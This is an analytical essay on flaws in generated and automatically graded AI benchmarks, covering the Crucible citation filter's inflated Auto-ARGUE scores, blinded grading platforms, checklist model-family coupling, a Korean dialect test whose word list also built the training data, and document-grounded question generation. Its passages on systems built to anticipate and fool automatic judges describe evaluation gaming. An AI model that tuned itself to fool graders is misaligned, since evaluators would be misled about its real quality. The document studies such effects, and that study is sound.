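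Human graders were stricter than Auto-ARGUE with every system in RAGTIME, so the level of Crucible's scores is less damaging than it looks. Crucible's eight filtered runs with both grades averaged 0.94 under Auto-ARGUE and 0.57 under human grading, while auto_swarm, a run that did not use Crucible, fell from 0.93 to 0.51. The scores fell partly because the human standard counted a partly supported sentence as unsupported. Also, because of an error in distributing the work, GPT-5 Mini filled in 7,961 of the 25,032 citation labels, and Lawrie and colleagues found its labels very strict.

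The most direct evidence comes from comparing one filtered run with a similar run that had no filter.

| RAGTIME run | Auto-ARGUE | Mostly people |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.827 | 0.487 |
| Citation check | 0.946 | 0.541 |
| Gain | 0.119 | 0.054 |

By this comparison, a little under half of the measured gain was real. The share of unsupported sentences fell from 17% to 5% according to Auto-ARGUE, but only from 51% to 46% according to the human grades. These figures are only a rough guide, because they come from one pair of runs and many of the labels were machine-made.

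A lenient check can't do much better than this. Auto-ARGUE accepted 83% of the unfiltered run's sentences, while people accepted 49%. Even if Auto-ARGUE accepted every sentence that people did, deleting the sentences it rejected would only raise the share people accepted to 59% (49 out of 83). Auto-ARGUE's own score would rise to 100%, apart from random variation in its verdicts. The calculation is approximate because Crucible can replace a rejected sentence with another.

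Crucible's filtered runs still took seven of the top eight places for citation support among the 47 multilingual runs under human grading. The automatic grader, Auto-ARGUE, was much worse at telling these runs apart. Of the eight filtered runs, the one that people scored highest came seventh under Auto-ARGUE.

In the RAG track, the version with the best-supported citations ranked second among all graded runs for citation support. However, it scored only 0.23 for coverage of the most important checklist items, while the best systems reached 0.50.

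### Secret checklists and blinded platforms

Dietz and colleagues warn against publishing a grader's prompts and checklists, because developers can then build them into their systems, deliberately or not. But other researchers need these materials to reproduce a result or to find flaws in the grader. As a compromise, Dietz and colleagues propose sharing test collections through platforms that support blinded evaluation, where developers can have a system tested without seeing the grading materials.

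One example is TREC Auto-Judge, which tests automatic graders using a platform called TIRA. Participants can submit working software rather than just its output, and the organisers keep the software so that they can retest it when someone invents a new way to fool graders. A pilot compared each automatic grader's ranking of the systems with the official ranking, using anonymised reports from four of the 2025 tracks. Dietz and colleagues have added Crucible's attacks to the project's tests, so that graders are tested against systems that try to anticipate them.

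Blinding prevents developers from copying a checklist, but they can still predict one, including by learning from old checklists. For the 2025 tracks, Crucible's developers trained the step that selects its questions on human checklists from NeuCLIR 2024, so that it favoured questions like those assessors had written. In RAGTIME, this raised coverage under automatic grading to about 0.33, from 0.27 when the system chose the questions that came up in the most documents. The size of the gain is uncertain because the weaker run's coverage was only 0.012 under human grading, which suggests that something else was wrong with it.

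Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that no fixed safeguard will last, because developers can build groups of judges, varied prompts and even hidden labels into their systems. She therefore recommends collecting new human judgments of current systems in every evaluation cycle, arguing that human judgment cannot become a reusable part of a system in the same way. This is true of judgments people have not yet made, but Crucible's trained selection step shows that a system can learn some of past assessors' preferences.

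### Checklists from a different model family

New human checklists are expensive, so DoGMaTiQ tries to make machine-written ones harder for candidates to match. Li and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the questions for one version and Llama write them for another. They used Auto-ARGUE to score RAGTIME's runs for coverage with each checklist, and ranked the runs by score. They then calculated Kendall's tau between each ranking and two others based on the human checklist, one graded by Auto-ARGUE and the other by people.

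| Source of the checklist | Agreement with Auto-ARGUE using the human checklist, 59 runs | The same, 12 runs | Agreement with human grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoGMaTiQ with Claude | 0.734 | 0.748 | 0.505 |
| DoGMaTiQ with Llama | 0.319 | 0.485 | 0.505 |
| GINGER with Claude | 0.640 | 0.545 | 0.421 |
| People | not applicable | not applicable | 0.578 |

Ten Crucible-based runs scored far higher on the Llama checklists than other runs that did equally well on the human checklist. This did not happen with the Claude checklists, although the rest of the procedure was largely the same. This suggests that the advantage depended on a shared model as well as a shared method.

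The inflated scores explain only part of Llama's poor result. The middle column includes only each team's top-priority run, 12 in all, so at most one of them used Crucible. Without the group of ten, Llama's agreement rose to 0.485 but stayed well below Claude's. Li and colleagues also noticed that Llama's questions were less tailored to the person requesting the report.

In the last column, which uses fully human grading, the two versions of DoGMaTiQ did equally well, except on a form of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, where Claude's version scored 0.383 and Llama's 0.287. Human graders ranked Crucible's best run 13th for coverage, but Auto-ARGUE, using the same human checklist, ranked none of Crucible's runs higher than 29th. The Llama version may have done as well as it did because its checklist favoured Crucible, which would have partly offset this underrating.

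Even the human checklist reached only 0.578 when Auto-ARGUE did the matching, so much of the disagreement with people comes from the grader rather than the questions. The Claude checklists came fairly close to the human checklist's figure, and closer still on the NeuCLIR requests, where they reached 0.586 against 0.630 for the human checklist.

The protection also depends on which models the candidates use. Li and colleagues expect that if Crucible ran on Claude, its scores would be inflated again. Organisers would have to keep the checklist's model family out of every candidate, as with a judge reserved for grading search systems.

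## A Korean dialect test whose word list also produced the training data

Crucible scored highest on checklists written by the language model it ran on. A shared word list can favour a system in a similar way. In *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, Han (2026) trained models to write Korean dialects using text generated from a list of dialect words, then scored their writing by counting words from the same list. By one such count, a model trained on this artificial dialect beat a model trained on real dialect. Contamination does not explain the result, because people had produced the test sentences and none of those sentences leaked into the training data.

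### One list, two uses

AI Hub, a South Korean data platform, offers transcribed conversations from five dialect regions. Its licence lets researchers release models trained on the text but not the text itself. To find out how far synthetic training text could replace real text, Han built a benchmark of 1,000 items, 200 for each region, with three tasks. A model translates a dialect sentence into standard Korean (comprehension), names the region a sentence comes from (identification), and rewrites a standard sentence in the dialect of a given region (writing).

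Han scored the writing in two ways. The first counts markers, which are words and endings typical of a regional dialect. It gives a dialectness score for how many of the words carry a marker, and a region match score for whether the markers fit the requested region. The second uses chrF, as Xu and colleagues did, to measure the overlap in character sequences between the output and a human dialect sentence.

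A language model wrote sentences in standard Korean for the synthetic training data, and a program replaced some of their words and endings with dialect markers. Han had taken these markers from the training portion of the AI Hub conversations, which was also the source of the scoring list. When Han deleted from the scoring list every form the program's rules could produce, nothing remained for any of the five regions. For Gangwon, the rules could produce all 8,802 markers on the scoring list and 1,218 other forms.

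Han calls this metric-construction coupling, meaning that the metric rewards features from the same inventory that the pipeline used to make a candidate's training data.

### A recovery rate above 100%

Han trained copies of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, on different data and compared them by their recovery rate:

recovery = (score after synthetic training − original score) ÷ (score after real training − original score)

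A recovery of 50% means that synthetic data produced half the improvement that real data did. In the next table, the model trained on synthetic data had 26,600 training examples, and the one trained on real data had 8,600.

| Measure | Original model | Synthetic data | Real data | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (chrF) | 50.69 | 69.45 | 80.14 | 63.7% |
| Identification (accuracy) | 24.7% | 74.6% | 79.4% | 91.2% |
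| Writing: dialectness | 0.0337 | 0.1329 | 0.1412 | 92.3% |
| Writing: region match | 0.1025 | 0.6879 | 0.5934 | 119.3% |
| Writing: similarity to human sentences (chrF) | 45.19 | 58.97 | 64.21 | 72.4% |

On region match, synthetic data raised the score by 0.5854 and real data by 0.4909, a recovery of 119.3%. On similarity to human sentences, recovery was only 72.4%, and no model trained on synthetic data beat the one trained on real data.

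A recovery above 100% is a reason to check how a test was made, because models usually do better when trained on real data than on synthetic data. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (Anikina, Cegin and colleagues, 2025) compared equal amounts of real and synthetic training data on three classification tasks in 11 languages. Real data beat every method of generating synthetic data in all 33 combinations except German sentiment analysis. *Mitigating Data Scarcity for Low-Resource Discourse Classification* (2026) found that, on an Urdu test, models trained on human data were 24 to 28 percentage points more accurate than models trained on the same amount of synthetic data. Using all the available synthetic data narrowed the gap by only two or three points.

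Synthetic data can also outperform real data without the test favouring it. *BhashaKritika* (2025) describes a small model that scored as well or slightly better on outside tests in Indian languages when its further training used synthetic text rather than web text. Recovery can also exceed 100% by chance if real data improves scores so little that the formula divides by a number close to zero.

A test can be unsound without showing this warning sign. Han's synthetic model was trained on three times as many examples as the real-data model. For a synthetic model trained on 8,600 examples, the published scores give a recovery of 99.1% on region match, 75.2% on dialectness and 67.9% on similarity to human sentences. None of these figures passes 100%, even though the scoring list and the rules overlapped just as much as before.

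Coupling can also mislead a developer choosing between training methods. Han's first synthetic sentences read like written prose, so rules drawn from conversation often did not apply to them. Asking the language model for colloquial sentences roughly doubled how often the rules applied. With 8,600 examples, this raised recovery from 83% to 99% on region match and from 64% to 75% on dialectness. A developer with only these marker scores would have seen a large improvement, but similarity to human sentences improved by only about two points, and comprehension fell slightly.

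### Withholding a fifth of the markers

To test whether access to the list caused the high marker scores, Han split the list before generating any training text. Han put 80% of the markers in the rules and kept the other 20% for scoring.

At first, a public dictionary bypassed the split between the two parts, and a marker withheld from one region's rules could still enter the training data through another region's rules. Han closed off the dictionary, banned the withheld markers from all five regions' rules, and removed training examples to which the rules had added a withheld marker.

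The two models in the main comparison each had 8,600 training examples, with the same mix of tasks and regions, and used the same training settings. The next table gives their recovery rates. Its first two rows count only the withheld markers, so they are not comparable with the marker scores above.

| Measure | Rules had every marker | Rules had 80% of markers |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectness, withheld markers | 91.8% | 8.1% |
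| Region match, withheld markers | 101.9% | 25.6% |
| Comprehension | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Identification | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Similarity to human sentences | 67.9% | 70.2% |

The three measures that don't use the marker list rose by two or three points, which is no more than the differences between two runs of the same method with different random seeds (6.2, 2.0 and 4.9 points respectively).

A second model without the withheld markers, trained on a separately drawn sample of 8,758 examples, recovered 8.4% on dialectness and 28.1% on region match. A third, trained on 8,590 examples drawn from a larger pool, recovered 28.1% and 47.5%. All three scored far below the model whose rules had every marker, but the third model's results leave the exact size of the drop uncertain.

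The separation was imperfect because the scoring program also counts any word with a listed ending, and 239 of the 8,600 training examples contained such a word. These leaks should raise a model's score on withheld markers, so they are unlikely to explain the fall. The missing markers were also not the only difference between the two training sets in the main comparison, which shared only 66.2% of their source sentences.

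### What the fall shows

A large fall was almost certain, because a model can hardly write dialect words that its training never included. The result is still useful because it shows that the marker score is a poor guide to anything else. Two models with similar results on the other three measures recovered 91.8% and 8.1% of the same score, and they differed mainly in which words the rules could use. Neither figure is a good estimate of general skill in dialect.

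The full list favours the synthetic model, but the withheld markers favour the real-data model. They came from the same collection of conversations as the real-data model's training examples, so that model had a chance to learn them.

*Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) raised a similar objection to keeping training and test words separate. It describes models that decide whether one word names a kind of another, as "dog" names a kind of "animal". A model can do well by memorising that "animal" usually names a category, without comparing the two words. When the training and test sets had no words in common, the best method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.901 to 0.700. But the paper argues that in ordinary use a model has usually met at least one of the two words before, and can reasonably use what it knows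 about it. Similarly, a user of a dialect model mostly needs common words, and a good set of rules would cover many of them.

The other three measures could miss harm to the model's dialect writing. Comprehension and identification test only reading. Similarity to human sentences tests writing, but chrF can reward a model for leaving standard Korean as it is, because a dialect sentence shares most of its characters with the standard version. In *Steering LLMs toward Korean Local Speech* (Park, Yu and Kim, 2025), five models translated standard Korean into three dialects, and a trained classifier checked whether the output was in the right one. Without examples to follow, Llama 3.1 succeeded 3% of the time but scored 68.97 on chrF++, a variant of chrF, while Gemini 1.5 succeeded 93% of the time and scored 39.50.

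Han's model without the withheld markers changed its input less than the model whose rules had every marker, scoring 87.4 against 80.9 on a measure that rises as a model alters the sentence less. Staying closer to standard Korean could have kept its chrF score from reflecting some loss of dialect.

The published scores suggest such a loss. On the full list, dialectness fell from 0.1145 to 0.0794. If the score is a simple sum over markers, the withheld ones account for about 70% of this fall. The rest would come from markers that the rules could still use, which the model wrote about 13% less often, probably because its training sentences contained fewer dialect words overall. This reduction does not undermine Han's main conclusion, since it is too small to have lowered recovery from 91.8% to 8.1%.

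Han collected no human ratings, which could have shown how much dialect skill each model really had. The experiments cover only one language and one base model. The test sentences also favour the real-data model because they came from the same collection as its training text, so even the 72.4% may understate what synthetic data can do.

### How much of the scoring list the rules can produce

Han's coverage statistic puts a number on the overlap:

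coverage = markers on the scoring list that the rules can produce ÷ all markers on the scoring list

If a scoring list has 1,000 markers and the rules can produce 750 of them, coverage is 0.75. The list Han first used had a coverage of 1 in every region.

To see how coverage affects recovery, Han needed dialect words that the rules could not produce, and took them from the human test sentences. Han then drew 200 scoring lists at each of five coverage levels, each with 1,168 words per region, and used every list to score the same stored outputs, so that only the list varied. The next table gives dialectness recovery for the model with 26,600 synthetic examples. The range covers the middle 95% of the lists, and the last column gives the real-data model's lead over the original model.

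| Coverage | Median recovery | Range | Real-data lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −54.8% | −191.4% to 9.5% | 0.0146 |
| 0.25 | −0.9% | −70.4% to 40.9% | 0.0213 |
| 0.5 | 32.8% | −7.9% to 63.9% | 0.0281 |
| 0.75 | 58.6% | 30.2% to 79.6% | 0.0356 |
| 1 | 84.8% | 73.7% to 96.8% | 0.0448 |

Depending on the list, the same outputs therefore look much worse than the original model's or nearly as good as the real-data model's. A negative recovery means that the model used fewer of the listed words after synthetic training than before it. These low figures are unstable because the formula divides by the real-data model's lead, which is only a third as large at zero coverage as at full coverage. The words that the rules don't cover are also rarer. Judging by Han's frequency-weighted version of the statistic, they appear a little more than half as often as the others, so the lists differ in word frequency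 as well as coverage.

The sweep also gives a rough estimate of recovery on a neutral list. The rules could not produce 32.6% to 51.5% of the distinct dialect words in the human test sentences, depending on the region. A list drawn from those sentences without regard to the rules would therefore have a coverage of about 0.49 to 0.67. At those levels, the table implies a typical recovery of roughly 30% to 50%, compared with 92.3% on the original list.

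Coverage is easy to compute, and a developer can check it before training anything. But it requires two lists that someone can write out and compare, so it works for rules and word lists but not for a language model's tendencies. High coverage shows that a score could be inflated, but not by how much.

Han suggests building a scoring list from an outside source, such as a published dialect dictionary. Another option is a trained classifier like the one Park and colleagues used. *AL-QASIDA* (2024) scores Arabic dialects with two classifiers, multiplying one's estimate of how dialectal a text is by the other's estimate that it comes from the right country. Han borrowed the idea of multiplying two such scores but calculated both from the marker list.

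### Splitting the source before construction

The same problem affects tests of whether models follow precise instructions. IFEval, a popular benchmark, uses 25 templates for constraints that a program can check, such as mentioning a word at least three times. Developers have used the same templates to generate training data. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, therefore wrote 58 new constraints for testing and 29 others for training. The model Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on the new test. Some of that gap exists because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included hard constraints.

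They then trained an earlier version of the same model on the 29 training constraints and IFEval's 25. Its score on the 58 test constraints, which it had not been trained on, rose from 25.5 to 44.6. A split list is a fairer measure of skill for instruction following than for vocabulary, because learning to count words or copy text helps with new constraints of a similar kind, while learning one dialect word rarely helps with another.

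Training and test data also have to differ in whatever the score depends on. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, generated training tasks and a benchmark with one pipeline, and used the benchmark's scoring formula as the training reward. The two sets covered different topics but had the same format and types of constraint. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 39.9 points on their own benchmark, but by only 0.3 to 1.1 points on four outside ones. Some of the larger gain may be real skill at an unusual task, drafting documents with different rules for each section.

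A word list can distort a test by selecting its items. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026) examined a pool of 2,000 texts for testing systems that detect expressions of grievance. Half had high scores on a word list. The other half was supposed to be random, but 985 of those 1,000 texts scored zero and the rest scored close to zero. The pool therefore left out texts with intermediate scores, where the list was probably least reliable.

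Some developers now split their source material before they generate any data. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes synthetic legal messages built from themes, word lists, templates and invented organisations. Each ingredient and its paraphrases may appear in either training or one of the evaluation sets, but not both. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026) concerns systems that find the right skill for an AI agent's task. The developers set aside about 3,000 skills, 9% of the total, before generating training data. The build stops if any of these skills appears in that data as a correct answer, a wrong option or the starting point for an invented task.

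Splitting by ingredient can leave a test small or unrepresentative. The vocabulary split in the 2016 study reduced the dataset from 70,679 word pairs to 28,295, because it discarded pairs whose words fell on different sides of the split. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026), a test of how well systems read the structure of forms, assigns whole templates to either training or testing so no layout appears in both. Only 11 of its 70 templates are in the test set. Government and immigration forms make up more than a quarter of the training templates, but the test set has none.

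## Questions generated from supplied documents

Han suggested taking the scoring list for a dialect test from an outside source, and some developers apply the same idea to whole benchmarks. They supply a document, such as a textbook chapter or a government report, and a language model writes questions and answers from it.

Supplying a document mainly improves the answer key. A generator that writes questions and answers from memory tends to repeat its mistakes when it later takes the test, as on the exams that Yuan and colleagues studied. If it instead consults a document while writing but not while taking the test, there is little reason to expect its mistakes in reading the document to match its mistakes in recalling the same facts. The document can also be newer than the candidates' training data, so that no candidate has seen it.

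### How YourBench turns a document into a test

Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025), in *YourBench*, describe an open-source pipeline that works in six steps:

1. **Conversion.** A program turns web pages, PDFs and other files into plain text, and a vision model describes any images.
2. **Splitting.** A program cuts the text into chunks. Once a chunk has reached a minimum length, it ends where the next sentence differs enough in meaning or would make the chunk too long. The program also joins randomly chosen chunks, for questions that draw on several passages.
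3. **Summary.** A language model summarises the whole document.
4. **Writing.** Several models each receive the summary and a chunk. They write questions and answers, and quote the words in the chunk that support each answer.
5. **Citation check.** A program looks for each quotation in the chunk and drops the item unless the average match exceeds 0.85.
6. **Removal of duplicates.** A program groups questions that mean nearly the same, keeps one from each group, and gives it a weight that grows with the size of the group.

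The citation check allows for small copying errors. If 90 characters of a 100-character quotation match a stretch of the same length in the chunk, the score is 0.9. But the check only establishes that the quoted words are in the document. Suppose a chunk contains the sentence "The treaty was signed in 1951 and took effect in 1953." If the question is when the treaty took effect, an item with 1951 as its answer and this sentence as its quotation would get a perfect score.

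Twenty annotators rated 2,000 of the pipeline's questions, with three people rating each one. They judged about 85% to be clear, sensible and answerable from the text. These criteria apply to the questions, so the figure does not measure how often the answer key was right.

The generators worked from the same documents, but their questions differed in validity and variety. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share of valid questions, at 96%, and the least variety. Qwen2.5 32B had the most variety, with 81% valid. Using several generators should even out such differences, but the weighting in the last step partly undoes this. Facts that appear in many models' questions count for more than facts that appear in only one model's, so the subjects that language models in general tend to write questions about gain influence over the score.

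### Rebuilding part of MMLU

To test the pipeline, Shashidhar and colleagues used a few Wikipedia pages per subject to rebuild seven subjects of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. The whole exercise cost less than $15. They tested eight Llama and Qwen models from 2023 and 2024 on both the original and rebuilt versions. Ranking the models by their average accuracy over the seven subjects gave the same order on both versions (Spearman's rho of 1.00).

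They describe the new questions as consistently harder. The published scores show a more mixed picture when averaged over the eight models.

| Subject | Original MMLU | Generated version |
|---|---|---|
| Social science | 83.4% | 47.7% |
| World religions | 81.1% | 52.7% |
| International law | 79.4% | 77.2% |
| Astronomy | 75.3% | 66.7% |
| Nutrition | 75.3% | 77.7% |
| Anatomy | 65.6% | 73.2% |
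| Virology | 51.4% | 57.8% |
| All seven | 73.1% | 64.7% |

Three of the seven subjects became easier, and the drops in social science and world religions more than account for the overall fall. In social science, seven of the eight models scored between 46% and 52% on the generated questions, compared with 80% to 92% on the original ones. Either very hard questions or an answer key with many errors could narrow the range of scores like this. The annotators' check does not help determine which, because it covered questions from other documents.

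The perfect rank correlation also depended partly on luck. The models in second, third and fourth place on the generated test were within 0.6 points of one another, and the published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.9 points in each average. Rho is 1.00 when the averages are recalculated from the paper's subject scores, but 0.93 with the printed averages, some of which do not match those scores.

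Across the 56 individual scores (eight models in seven subjects), rho was 0.30. This low correlation mostly reflects changes in difficulty between subjects. Within social science, the two versions still ranked the models similarly, with a rho of 0.88.

These results don't show whether the pipeline favours its own generators. Shashidhar and colleagues do not name the models that wrote the MMLU questions, so readers can't tell whether any of the eight candidates was related to them. The candidates also ranged from Llama 2 7B to Qwen2.5 72B, and models that differ so much are likely to rank similarly on two tests. The material was also not new to the candidates, which had almost certainly trained on Wikipedia.

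### The same documents with different generators

In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) tested a similar method more thoroughly. A model reads one section of a document, lists topics worth testing, and writes one question for each topic, with an answer and an explanation. The researchers chose datasets of passages, such as Wikipedia paragraphs and biomedical abstracts, that already had human-written questions, and had the models write new questions about the same passages.

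In the first version of the study, which used six datasets, the rank correlation (rho) between candidates' results on the generated and human tests was 0.97 when a group of five generators wrote multiple-choice questions. In a later version with 12 datasets, it was 0.91. The scores themselves agreed less closely. The Pearson correlation between candidates' accuracy on the two tests, dataset by dataset, was 0.75 in the first version and 0.74 in the second. For open-ended questions, the rank correlation fell from 0.92 in the first version to 0.61 in the second.

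Many of the human-written questions made no sense without their passage and had no wrong options, so Llama 4 Maverick reworded them and added wrong options. This could have made the two tests more alike, but the choice of model mattered little. With two other models in its place, the multiple-choice rho in the first version was 0.94 and 0.98.

The results for single generators are more informative than the group results. The next table gives the rank correlation with the human questions in the first version.

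| Generator | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| o4-mini | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| phi-4 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.84 |

All six models had the same passages, so the differences come from the models themselves. GPT-4.1 mini packed so much detail into its multiple-choice questions that nearly every candidate scored close to 100%. Microsoft's phi-4 often wrote questions that strayed from the text. For example, it turned a passage about Queen Victoria's isolated childhood into a question about how the British Empire's educational policies shaped the leadership qualities needed in the 21st century.

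Better generators also added material of their own. Of 120 open-ended items checked by hand in the later version, 111 had correct answers, but the document fully supported only 104 items. Most of the other 16 either referred to the document or contained correct facts that the generator had added from memory. The passage for one physics item lacked the information needed to answer whether an MRI scanner's changing magnetic fields would disrupt a pacemaker. When a generator relies on memory, it can again write a mistake into the answer key that it will repeat when it answers the question.

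However, the error rate was only 7.5% (nine of 120 answers), so a generator that repeated all its mistakes would score at most 7.5 percentage points higher than an equally able rival that repeated none.

Documents also introduce errors. One item relied on a table that left out some renewable sources, so Germany's renewable share of electricity in 2020 appeared to be 2.4%. The checkers counted the answer as correct because it followed from the text. Such an error makes the test worse, but it doesn't favour the generator, which didn't introduce it.

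### Whether Gemma 3 led on its own questions

Majurski and Matuszek also tried their method on two academic papers, one about robotic prosthetic hands and one about benchmark contamination. Google's Gemma 3 models ranked in the middle on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, the 12B and 27B versions beat every other candidate, including much larger models. The researchers call this "surprisingly strong".

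Gemma may have written the questions. Gemma 3 27B was one of the five generators in the main experiment, but the account of the case study doesn't name the generator. Even if Gemma did write them, that would not explain the results very well. If choosing the topics had helped Gemma, it should have helped on the multiple-choice questions too, unless a different model wrote those.

The grading is at least as likely a cause. Under the published prompt for grading open-ended answers, the judge must decide whether the submission contains the content of the expected answer, and must ignore style. A candidate that writes long answers covering many possibilities has a better chance of including that content, but this doesn't help it on multiple-choice questions. Comparing the lengths of the candidates' answers would be a simple check.

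The later version of the study tested for self-preference by calculating each candidate's average accuracy on each generator's open-ended questions. Candidates rarely scored highest on their own questions, and the researchers concluded that there was no self-preference. This comparison could miss a modest effect, because the generators' questions differed so much in difficulty. Relative scores like those of Yuan and colleagues would correct for that. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Majurski and Matuszek recommend combining several generators to avoid a "known slight self-bias".

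### Valid questions that are too easy

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to generate only the questions, keeping the documents and answers under human control. They regenerated parts of two human-written benchmarks, CondaQA and DROP, from the same Wikipedia passages. CondaQA tests whether a model understands what a negated statement implies, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities, such as counting or subtracting figures in a passage.

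The instructions written for crowd workers produced few valid questions, so the researchers wrote new prompts over several rounds of checking. With the final prompts, GPT-4 Turbo wrote eight questions for each passage, and the researchers kept the first that passed a series of filters run by a language model. One of the researchers judged 72.8% of the questions generated for CondaQA and 88.7% of those generated for DROP to be valid. When 16 language-processing researchers compared generated questions with the originals, they rated the generated ones valid slightly more often for both CondaQA (64.5% against 58.1%) and DROP (81.2% against 78.1%).

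To test difficulty, Gill and colleagues dropped the invalid questions and had three people answer each remaining question. They kept a question only if at least two people agreed, so mistakes by GPT-4 Turbo in the answer key cannot explain the results below. CondaQA asks the same question about four versions of a passage, and the columns headed "all four" show how often a model was right on all four. The DROP figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that share words with the key.

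| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | All four, human | All four, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

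On average, the generated questions raised scores by about 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. Part of the rise may come from filtering, since the researchers removed questions that people disagreed about only from the generated set, and those were probably the harder ones. They suggest that the generated questions follow systematic patterns or lack the creativity of human ones. They add that the structured prompts that made the questions valid may also have made them easier.

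The five models ranked in the same order on both versions of DROP. On CondaQA the order changed a great deal. GPT-4o moved from last to first, and GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the questions, fell from second to fourth, so there is no sign here that its own questions favoured it.

In the columns for all four versions, the three OpenAI models gained between 6 and 10.5 points on the questions from OpenAI's generator, while Qwen lost about one and Llama lost almost 15, falling from first place to last. These results are more suspicious, because an advantage for the generator's own family would look like this. Any such advantage would have to come from the questions or the edited passages, since people supplied the answers. But the published percentages are consistent only with 43 or 44 sets of questions in each version, so a few questions could account for much of the difference. On the DROP scores,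 Llama and Qwen gained about as much as the OpenAI models.

### Questions drawn from a graph

A pipeline can also favour one type of system by how it selects material from the documents. GraphRAG systems have a language model extract entities, such as people and places, and the relations between them. They store these as a graph, with entities as nodes and relations as edges, and use it to find material for an answer instead of searching the passages directly. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, re-examined claims that such systems, including LightRAG, beat plain passage search.

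Earlier comparisons had given the question writer only the beginning and end of each document. For a Harry Potter novel, this produced questions that readers could not answer from the novel, such as how to predict box-office success. A language model then chose the better of two systems' answers, and it tended to prefer whichever came first. When Zeng and colleagues had it compare two sets of answers from the same system, the win rates could differ by more than 30%. The judge also preferred longer answers, and its verdicts varied when it repeated a comparison.

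The new procedure shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders, lengthens the shorter answer to match the longer one, and repeats the whole evaluation several times. LightRAG had beaten plain search by 72% to 28% under the old procedure, but plain search narrowly beat LightRAG under the new one. LightRAG usually wrote longer answers, and the old procedure had always put them first. FastGraphRAG still beat the other systems, but mostly by less than ten points.

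Zeng and colleagues replaced the questions as well as the judging. A language model builds a graph from the documents, and a program randomly picks a node, an edge or a larger connected part of the graph. The model then writes a question about that part. It also uses the original text, which the researchers included to keep the questions faithful to the source even if the graph was poor.

That protects the facts in a question but not the choice of what to ask about. A detail that the model never extracts as an entity or a relation is unlikely to become the subject of a question. A GraphRAG system with similar extraction will tend to miss the same details without losing points, while plain search gets no credit for being able to find them. Questions about how two entities are related also favour systems that store relations explicitly.

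LightRAG lost its lead even though this coupling should help graph systems, which makes that result more convincing. FastGraphRAG's remaining advantage is less certain, because the origin of the questions could explain some of it. Zeng and colleagues could measure the effect by adding questions about passages chosen at random, without the graph, and checking whether FastGraphRAG's lead shrinks.

### New documents and old knowledge

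YourBench includes 7,368 documents published after 1 March 2025, and its annotators checked questions generated from them. A model cannot have memorised a document published after its training data was collected, but developers may train later models on it.

Using documents newer than a candidate's training data also changes what the test measures. The candidate can't know facts that emerged after its training, so the tester has to supply the document with the question, and the test then measures reading rather than knowledge. Without the document, the candidate can answer only what it could have worked out anyway. Majurski and Matuszek generated questions from the US government's AI Action Plan of 2025, which came out after most of their candidates' training data ended. One question was why federally funded institutions should have to use DNA suppliers that screen their orders and customers.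 A candidate could easily guess the expected answer, that this prevents harmful misuse, without having seen the plan.

Supplying a document also does not determine how hard the questions are. Scores were eight points lower on average on the rebuilt MMLU subjects, but 21 points higher on the regenerated DROP questions. *STELLAR-E* (Sordo, Du and colleagues, 2026) generated a test without source documents. Scores on that test, assigned by a model judge, were on average 5.7% higher than on existing benchmarks, which is within the range of the document-based tests.

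Most of the facts in the answer key therefore come from the supplied document, as long as the generator keeps to the text. The generator still determines the topic, wording and difficulty of each question, which can affect the rankings. In the *RankJudge* experiment, both generators worked from the same source documents, yet each ranked higher on its own version. Anyone building a test from documents can repeat this check by having two unrelated models write questions from the same pages and comparing the rankings.

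## Generated benchmarks that checked for favouritism and found little

Models gained a clear advantage on exams whose questions and answer keys they had written, and on translation tests they had written and graded. Developers of other generated benchmarks checked them for the same advantage and found little. Three of these benchmarks use a program to decide whether a reply is right, which makes the generator's mistakes less likely to affect the score.

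### Web services under attack

*AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that tests whether models write secure code. Each item has a description of a small web service, tests that check whether the service works, and exploits, which are programs that attack it. The model being tested writes the service, and a program runs the tests and exploits against it. The main score is the share of services that pass every test and withstand every exploit.

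OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the descriptions, tests and exploits for 40 services. The pipeline tried out the tests and exploits on sample services written by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Coder. For each exploit, GPT-5 made a second version of a sample service, either adding the weakness or repairing it. The pipeline kept the exploit only if it succeeded against the version with the weakness and failed against the version without it.

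To check the method, von Arx and colleagues generated new tests for 28 services that already had expert-written ones. When checking whether a service worked, the generated tests gave the same result as the experts' tests on 80.9% of the models' solutions. The researchers found only one of the 71 generated exploits to be unsound.

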